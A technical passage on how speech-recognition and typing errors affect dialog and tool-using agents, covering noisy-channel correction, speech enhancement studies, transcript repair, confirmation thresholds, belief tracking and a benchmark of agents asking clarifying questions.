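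Errors in the simulator change what the agent learns, as a simple example shows. Suppose a correct booking earns 80 points, a wrong one loses 40, and asking the user to confirm deducts 2 but always reveals and corrects a wrong value. If the value is wrong with probability e, booking at once earns 80 − 120e on average, and confirming first earns 78. Confirming is therefore better when e exceeds about 1.7%. In a simulator without errors, booking at once is always better, so a well-trained agent learns to skip confirmation.

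| Error rate for intents and slots | Learned agent | Rule-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 41% |
| 10% | 79% | 21% |
| 20% | 76% | 12% |

At the highest error rate, the learned agent lost 14 points of task success, and the rule-based agent lost 29 of its 41 points. If a booking needs six values and each has a 20% chance of an error, all six are correct only 26% of the time, so the learned agent must have recovered from many errors. Li and colleagues found that the learned agent could learn to double-check values, which made conversations slightly longer.

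However, the rule-based agent is a weak baseline. It failed most conversations even without errors, and in a published example it went through a fixed list of questions without answering the user's question about which theater was available. The experiment also didn't isolate the benefit of noisy training, because it didn't include an agent trained without errors and then tested with them. Li and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2007 study by Lemon and Liu, in which policies trained in heavy noise transferred better to other conditions than policies trained in light noise.

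Wrong slot values hurt performance the most, as they later did in tool calls. An agent can notice a missing slot and ask about it, but a wrong value looks the same as a correct one. Raising the intent error rate from 0% to 20% made little difference. In 110 test conversations with eight people from the researchers' own organization, an agent trained with 5% slot errors again did significantly better than the rule-based one.

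The simulated errors probably favor asking again more than real errors would, because the error model appears to draw each error independently. A repeated value therefore arrives intact more often than it would on a real call. A simulator for voice agents could correct this by giving each caller a fixed voice, room and phone channel and running the speech through the actual recognizer. The reward must also cover the whole conversation, because a reward for single tool calls, as in ToolRL-DR, gives the agent no credit for asking a question.

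## Correcting the input or asking the user at run time

A developer who can't retrain a dialog system can still use software to repair the text or audio before the model receives it, or have the system check with the user before acting. Repair requires other information that indicates what the user meant, such as the surrounding words or a list of customers. If there is none, the system has to ask the user.

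### The noisy-channel rule

Classic spelling correctors treat a typo as a correct word that has passed through a noisy channel. If the user typed x, the corrector chooses the word

$$\hat w=\arg\max_w\,P(x\mid w)\,P(w)$$

The channel model P(x | w) is the probability that someone who means w types x, and the prior P(w) is the probability that someone means w. By Bayes' theorem, P(w | x) is the product of these two probabilities divided by P(x). Since P(x) is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the largest product is the most probable one given x.

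*Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) applies the rule to the typo "acress", using error probabilities from *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990). The corrector lists the dictionary words one edit away from the typo and scores each by multiplying the two probabilities in the table, both given in millionths.

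| Intended word | Chance of this typo | Frequency of the word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| across | 9.3 | 299 | 2,781 |
| actress | 117 | 23.1 | 2,703 |
| acres | 66.3 | 31.8 | 2,108 |
| access | 0.209 | 91.6 | 19 |
| caress | 1.64 | 1.7 | 3 |

(The figure for "acres" adds two probabilities, because the extra s may come before or after the original one.)

If the neighboring words are ignored, "across" is slightly more likely than "actress" as the correction for "acress". But the full phrase was "versatile acress whose", so the writer meant "actress". A prior that takes the neighboring words into account makes "actress" roughly 200 times as likely as "across".

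Many typos are harder to find because they produce another valid word. Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that these make up 25% to 40% of spelling errors. To catch them, the corrector has to check every word. It uses a probability α, such as 95%, that people type the word they mean, and replaces the typed word x with a candidate w when P(x | w)P(w) is greater than αP(x). In "two of thew", "the" scores 35 times higher than "thew" (muscular strength).

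The same arithmetic damages names and product codes. Suppose a shop has just added a headset called the KX72 to its older KX71. In the corrector's training text, the old code has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the new one 10⁻⁹. If one customer in 10,000 who wants a KX71 types 2 for 1, the scores for a correctly typed "KX72" are:

- KX71: 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸
- KX72: 0.95 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁹

The corrector changes the order to the wrong headset. It could also change a customer's rare surname, Thwe, to "the", which is one letter away.

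Careful correctors change a word only if the alternative is better by a set margin, log P(w | x) − log P(x | x) > θ. Requiring a factor of 20 would keep the KX72 from being changed, but it would also leave more real typos uncorrected. According to Jurafsky and Martin, Google's corrector never changes numbers, punctuation or single letters. For a dialog system, the better fix is usually a prior built from the current catalog and customer list. If both codes have a prior probability of 10⁻⁵, the KX72 is favored by a factor of about 10,000. Such a list doesn't help when a traveler types LAS for LAX, since both codes are on it.

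### Word recognizers and language models

A learned word recognizer replaces the hand-built probabilities with a neural network. Pruthi and colleagues built one to defend classifiers against deliberately chosen typos by extending Sakaguchi's corrector, which ignores the order of a word's inner letters. Their LSTM processes the whole sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position. They trained it on movie reviews with artificial errors. The training needs no sentiment labels, so one recognizer can serve several classifiers.

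The recognizer has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and outputs "unknown" for any other word. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling the unknown words: keeping what the user typed, using a second recognizer with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, or inserting the neutral word "a". The table gives BERT's accuracy on movie reviews with each corrector. Without a corrector, a single deliberately chosen typo cut accuracy to 45.8%.

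| Corrector | Words wrong after correction | No typos | One chosen typo | Two chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spell checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, keeping unknown words | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer with larger backup | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, inserting "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The larger backup restored more words, but inserting "a" gave the best protection because the classifier then receives nearly every misspelling of a rare word as "a".

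Replacing unknown words with "a" is a poor policy for a booking system, where the rare word may be the customer's name. In a second test, BERT judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, and this policy lowered its accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% because the recognizer altered correctly spelled names. Keeping unknown words did not lower accuracy on clean text, and accuracy was 84.5% under a one-letter attack. The test had only 200 examples, but names in a booking system's slots can be altered in the same way.

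A language model can also correct a request before the agent receives it, using much more context than an LSTM. But an agent that is a language model already has that context, so a separate correction step helps mainly if it adds information. Correcting the arguments the agent drafts, instead of the request, can do this. When the agent drafts a search for "Lndscape Architect", a program can compare the value with the list of valid professions and find a single close match. If it finds two close matches, the agent has a reason to ask the user which one they meant.

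### Cleaning the audio

Speech enhancement tries to remove noise from a recording before recognition. MetricGAN+, a widely used enhancer from 2021, divides the sound into short frames and frequency bands. A neural network assigns each cell of this grid a weight, M, and multiplies the loudness |X| of the cell by it:

$$\hat S[n,k]=M[n,k]\cdot|X[n,k]|$$

Here n is the frame and k is the band. The program gives low weights to cells that seem to contain mostly noise, then turns the grid back into sound.

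Removing noise from the audio before recognition often makes recognition worse. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested four recognizers on 500 mock medical consultations, both without added noise and with nine kinds or levels of it. Denoising with MetricGAN+ raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recognizer and noise condition. The table shows the results for hospital background noise at 10 dB, using a version of word error rate (WER) that ignores differences such as "5mg" and "five milligrams".

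| Recognizer | Noisy audio | After enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper (large) | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% |

Even without added noise, enhancement cost 1.3 to 3.2 points. The largest loss was 46.6 points, for Gemini in loud white noise.

Fela and Mowlaee (2026), in *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, measured how the damage affected intent classification. They transcribed 2,974 SLURP recordings with Whisper, had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite choose among 77 intents, and compared each choice with the one for the original recording.

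| Audio | Intent changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at 10 dB | 13.5% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| The same after MetricGAN+ | 31.8% | 18.9% | 2.5% |
| Loudspeaker echo | 83.6% | 58.4% | 2.5% |
| The same after echo cancellation | 40.4% | 24.0% | 2.4% |
| Reverberation, after removal software | 10.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% |

(The remaining changes were from one wrong intent to another.)

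Noise lowered intent accuracy by about 4 points on its own and by 16 when followed by enhancement. Some of the enhanced recordings produced fluent but unrelated transcripts. For example, "Book me a train ticket" was transcribed as "We're free to go", which the model assigned to a catch-all intent for odd remarks. Such transcripts give the language model no sign that anything is missing. The last row doesn't show whether removing reverberation helped, because Fela and Mowlaee didn't test the reverberant audio without the software.

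An enhancer computes its output E from the noisy audio A alone, so E can't contain more information about the request Y than A does. In terms of mutual information, I(E;Y) ≤ I(A;Y). The enhancer can only make the existing information easier for the recognizer to use, and a recognizer trained on thousands of hours of noisy speech may need little such help. The enhancer may also delete weak consonants along with the noise and add artifacts that were rare in the recognizer's training data. This usual explanation fits the results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

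Echo cancellation is different because it has a second input, a copy of what the loudspeaker played. It uses this copy to remove the assistant's own speech, or another caller's, when the microphone picks it up from the loudspeaker. In Fela and Mowlaee's test, the echo was at least as loud as the user's speech, and Whisper transcribed it instead of the request. Cancellation halved the number of changed intents.

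How good a recording sounds is a poor guide to whether the system will interpret it correctly. The speech enhancement model MetricGAN+ slightly improved PESQ, the standard measure of perceived quality that it is trained to maximize, but the number of changed intents more than doubled. Within any one condition, none of six quality measures correlated more than modestly with which recordings failed.

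Both studies used MetricGAN+, so they are weaker evidence about newer enhancers. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) tested SAM-Audio, a recent model that extracts a chosen sound from a mixture. On noisy English, it raised the WER of Whisper's second-smallest model from 10.5% to 21.7%. But Whisper's largest model had a WER of 119% on the same recordings before any processing, which suggests a fault in the set-up, so this is weak evidence that separation hurts recognition.

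Enhancement can still help a recognizer that lacks suitable training. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025), enhancement improved an unadapted Whisper's recognition of single words spoken by people with a motor speech disorder. Once Whisper had been trained on such speech, enhancement generally brought no further improvement. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that a conventional enhancer helped ordinary recognizers only in some cases but consistently helped one that uses discrete audio tokens, possibly because noise can replace one token with another. Developers should therefore compare error rates with and without enhancement on their own recordings. They should also check whether the device already suppresses noise, since operating systems often do so by default.

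### Repairing the transcript

A system can also leave the audio alone and choose among the recognizer's alternative transcripts. Rescoring gives each transcript h in the n-best list a combined score,

$$\log P_{\text{rec}}(h\mid A)+\lambda\log P_{\text{LM}}(h),$$

where the first term comes from the recognizer, the second from a separate language model, and λ sets how much the language model counts. A language model that has learned that small parties are more common can tip the choice from "a table for fifty" to "a table for fifteen". Rescoring still depends on the right words being on the list, and researchers measure this limit with the oracle WER, the rate they would get by always picking the best transcript.

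A corrector that writes its own text has no such limit. *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* (Allen, Miller and colleagues, 1996) describes an early one, which was part of TRAINS-95, a route-planning system built at the University of Rochester. The corrector applied the noisy-channel rule to whole transcripts, using a channel model based on counts of which words the recognizer had confused in earlier conversations. For example, it turned "go B X Syracuse" into "go via Syracuse". It still raised accuracy after the team retrained the recognizer's language model on the same conversations, so the two methods were not redundant.

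In the published transcripts, the corrector also inserted words the user never said. When a user said "via Cincinnati", the recognizer returned "D S X ANY", and the corrector changed this to "do S X Albany", which names another city on the map. In another request, the recognizer got "needs" right, but the corrector changed it to "instead".

Large language models write far more fluent corrections, which can make anything they make up harder to notice. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) cites a study by Min and Wang, who found models such as GPT-4o ineffective at direct correction because they invented content. It also cites work by Yang and colleagues in which free rewriting beat rescoring, but only if the model had information about the subject or had been trained for the task. The system in *Game-Oriented ASR Error Correction via RAG-Enhanced LLM* (2025) combines the two by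 giving a fine-tuned model background on the game that the players are discussing. The model also receives transcripts from several recognizers, shuffled so that it doesn't learn to favor one.

Public test sets can make free rewriting look better than it is, because a language model whose training data included the test sentences can restore them from memory. It couldn't do that for a new caller's words. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian, addresses this by testing on offline data as well as a public collection.

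A corrected transcript should also preserve signs of a recognition error. If the recognizer has turned "Danish food" into "the address food", an agent may notice the odd phrase and ask about it. If a corrector changes the phrase to "the address of the food place", the agent receives what looks like an ordinary request for an address. The agent can still catch the error if the system passes on the original transcript with the correction and treats any change to a name, number or negation as doubtful.

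### Warning the model, or adapting the recognizer

The easiest remedy for transcription errors would be to warn the model about them in the prompt. Jung and Choi (2026) tested this in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*. They converted 1,500 Korean questions to synthetic speech, added noise at seven levels from 20 to −10 dB, and transcribed the audio with Whisper. Four language models then answered each question from a written passage. In one condition, the prompt also said that the question came from a speech recognizer and might contain errors, and told the model to infer the original intent.

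| Model | Exact answers, no warning | With warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% | 64.8% | −0.7 points |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 51.6% | 48.2% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.4% | 69.0% | +0.6 points |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 70.8% | 70.5% | −0.3 points |

The warning failed even though the passage often contained the missing clue. In one example, Whisper turned "the Qing dynasty" into "the first dynasty", though the passage was about the Qing calendar. The models probably already used such clues when they could. A warning may also encourage a weaker model to reinterpret questions that were transcribed correctly, but Jung and Choi don't report whether that explains SOLAR's loss. Replacing the cascade with a speech LLM built on nearly the same 7-billion-parameter language model raised exact answers by an average of 5.5 points in noise.

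These models had to answer, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an agent were prompted to ask the user about doubtful words.

Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the recognizer to each recording and restores it afterwards. Nobody has the correct transcript at that moment, so the usual method makes the recognizer's own predictions more decisive. If p<sub>θ</sub>(k | t) is the probability of text unit k at step t, a few training steps change some of the weights θ to reduce the average entropy:

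$$H(\theta)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_k p_\theta(k\mid t)\log p_\theta(k\mid t)$$

Adjusting the weights this way should help if weights that suit the clear words in a noisy recording also suit the unclear ones. But the objective pushes the recognizer to be more certain, whether or not the certainty is justified. A recognizer that gives "fifty" 60% and "fifteen" 40% can lower its entropy by moving to 90% and 10%, even if the user said "fifteen", and the system then loses the low confidence score that would have prompted it to ask. A three-second request also provides few clear words to learn from. The extra training steps delay the reply, and a developer who rents a recognizer from another company usually can't run them at all.

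### Acting, confirming or asking again

Many dialog systems decide whether to check a value by comparing its confidence with thresholds. Above the highest one, the system acts. Lower down, it confirms, and below the lowest threshold it discards the value and asks for it again. Confirmation can take two forms:

- Explicit: "Do you want to fly to Boston?"
- Implicit: "What day do you want to fly to Boston?"

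Implicit confirmation takes no extra turn if the value is right, but the user has to notice a mistake and correct it by interrupting the system's plan.

Expected costs show where to put the thresholds. Let the nuisance of one extra question be 1, and suppose that a wrong booking costs 50 and that correcting a value the user has noticed costs 3. Users notice 95% of errors in an explicit question and 70% in an implicit one, and mentioning the value in passing costs 0.2. If the value is wrong with probability e, the expected costs are:

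- Act without checking: 50e
- Confirm implicitly: 0.2 + e(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 50) = 0.2 + 17.1e
- Confirm explicitly: 1 + e(0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 50) = 1 + 5.35e

Acting without confirmation has the lowest expected penalty when e is below about 0.6%, implicit confirmation from there to 6.8%, and explicit confirmation above that. For a request to play a song, the penalty for a mistake might be only 2. An explicit question carries a penalty of at least 1, so asking can't be better than acting unless the system is wrong more than half the time. A system that uses one threshold for all actions will therefore ask too often about songs or too rarely about flights.

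The comparison requires calibrated probabilities, and noise tends to make a system overconfident. Suppose its confidence is 94% when its accuracy is 87%. It assumes that e is 6% when it is actually 13%, so it confirms implicitly. The true expected loss is 2.4, compared with 1.7 for an explicit question.

A system that keeps mishearing a name can ask the user to spell it, but letters such as B, D, P and T sound alike, and agents in τ-Voice often failed even with spelled names. The noisy-channel rule is useful here too, with the customer list as the prior. If the agent hears "B, O, E" and the list has a Doe but no Boe, Doe is the better guess. However, matching to the nearest customer makes it easier to open the wrong person's account, so a second identity check matters even more.

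### Keeping a probability over what the user meant

Thresholds judge one turn at a time and throw away the alternatives. In 2007, Williams and Young set out a more general approach, which treats the user's goal as a hidden state and keeps a probability for every possible goal. For a goal s that stays the same during the conversation, the belief b(s) changes after each new observation o as follows:

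$$b'(s)=\frac{P(o\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s'}P(o\mid s',a)\,b(s')}$$

Here a is the system's last action, which matters because the meaning of "yes" depends on the question. Suppose the system starts with equal probabilities for three cities and asks for the destination twice. For each city, the first two columns give the probability of the recognizer's output in each turn if the user meant that city.

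| Destination | First answer | Second answer | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 19% |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 62% |
| Houston | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 19% |

Boston was second in both turns, so a system that stores only the best transcript would choose Austin and then Houston. The belief gives Boston a much higher probability than the other cities, though the system should still confirm it. The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, but errors in repeated answers on one call rarely are, so the belief can become too certain.

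Williams and Young's framework, a partially observable Markov decision process, also chooses the next action by its expected reward over the rest of the conversation. The value of asking a question therefore depends on how much the answer would change later decisions. But a flight request with 1,000 origins, 1,000 destinations and 365 dates has 365 million possible goals, so practical systems need approximations, such as keeping a separate belief for each slot.

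A language-model agent usually keeps its state as plain text without probabilities, but putting a scored n-best list in its prompt can restore some of their benefit.

### Committing first and correcting later

When a request was ambiguous, TRAINS-95 chose an interpretation and relied on the user to correct it, rather than cautiously confirming first. Allen and colleagues believed it was easier to fix a poor plan than to keep explaining a perfect one to a system that misrecognized so much speech.

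In their test, 16 students each planned five sets of train routes on a map. They alternated between speech and keyboard for the first four sets and chose which to use for the fifth. The speech recognizer had a word error rate of about 30%, while the typed input had an error rate of about 5%. Planning by speech still took only 68% as long as planning by keyboard, and the routes were of similar quality.

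Seven of the 44 speech tasks failed (16%), and none of the 36 keyboard tasks did. In four failures, recognition errors made the user's rejection of a route seem like acceptance, and later attempts to improve the route extended it past its destination. In the other three, the user misread what the system had done and stopped too early. So some users missed mistakes shown on a map in front of them, and a caller with no screen would probably miss more.

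Allen and colleagues didn't compare this policy with one that asked more questions. Their policy suited a task in which users could see each plan and easily replace it. In the expected-cost comparison, a wrong action in such a task would carry a small penalty, unlike a mistaken refund or flight cancellation.

### Do current agents ask?

In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine language-model agents on 2,620 conversations that begin with an incomplete request. In one, the user asks when a big game is without saying that the sport is basketball and the team is the Los Angeles Lakers. A simulated user supplies such details if the agent asks, then makes two more requests.

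The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 74.7% of the opening requests and 69.6% of all requests, but only 39.8% of conversations in full. GPT-5.4-mini completed the fewest opening requests, at 57.6%. These figures reflect several abilities, because an agent may ask the right question and then call the wrong tool. A separate score for handling clarifications, corrections and incomplete requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.91 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-highest score (0.80) despite its low completion rate on opening requests, so handling the conversation well didn't guarantee the right result. Another language model assigned all the scores, and its judgments of success agreed substantially with people's.

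*ToolTurns* provides only indirect evidence about noise. An agent can detect a missing team name by checking the function's parameters. But when a recognizer turns 22 degrees into 32, every parameter has a value, and nothing in the transcript indicates that the agent should ask. A direct test would give agents three versions of the same request, one correct, one missing the value, and one with a plausible wrong value and the recognizer's confidence score. It would count both wrong actions taken without asking and needless questions about correct requests, because an agent that confirms everything would avoid most errors but annoy its users.
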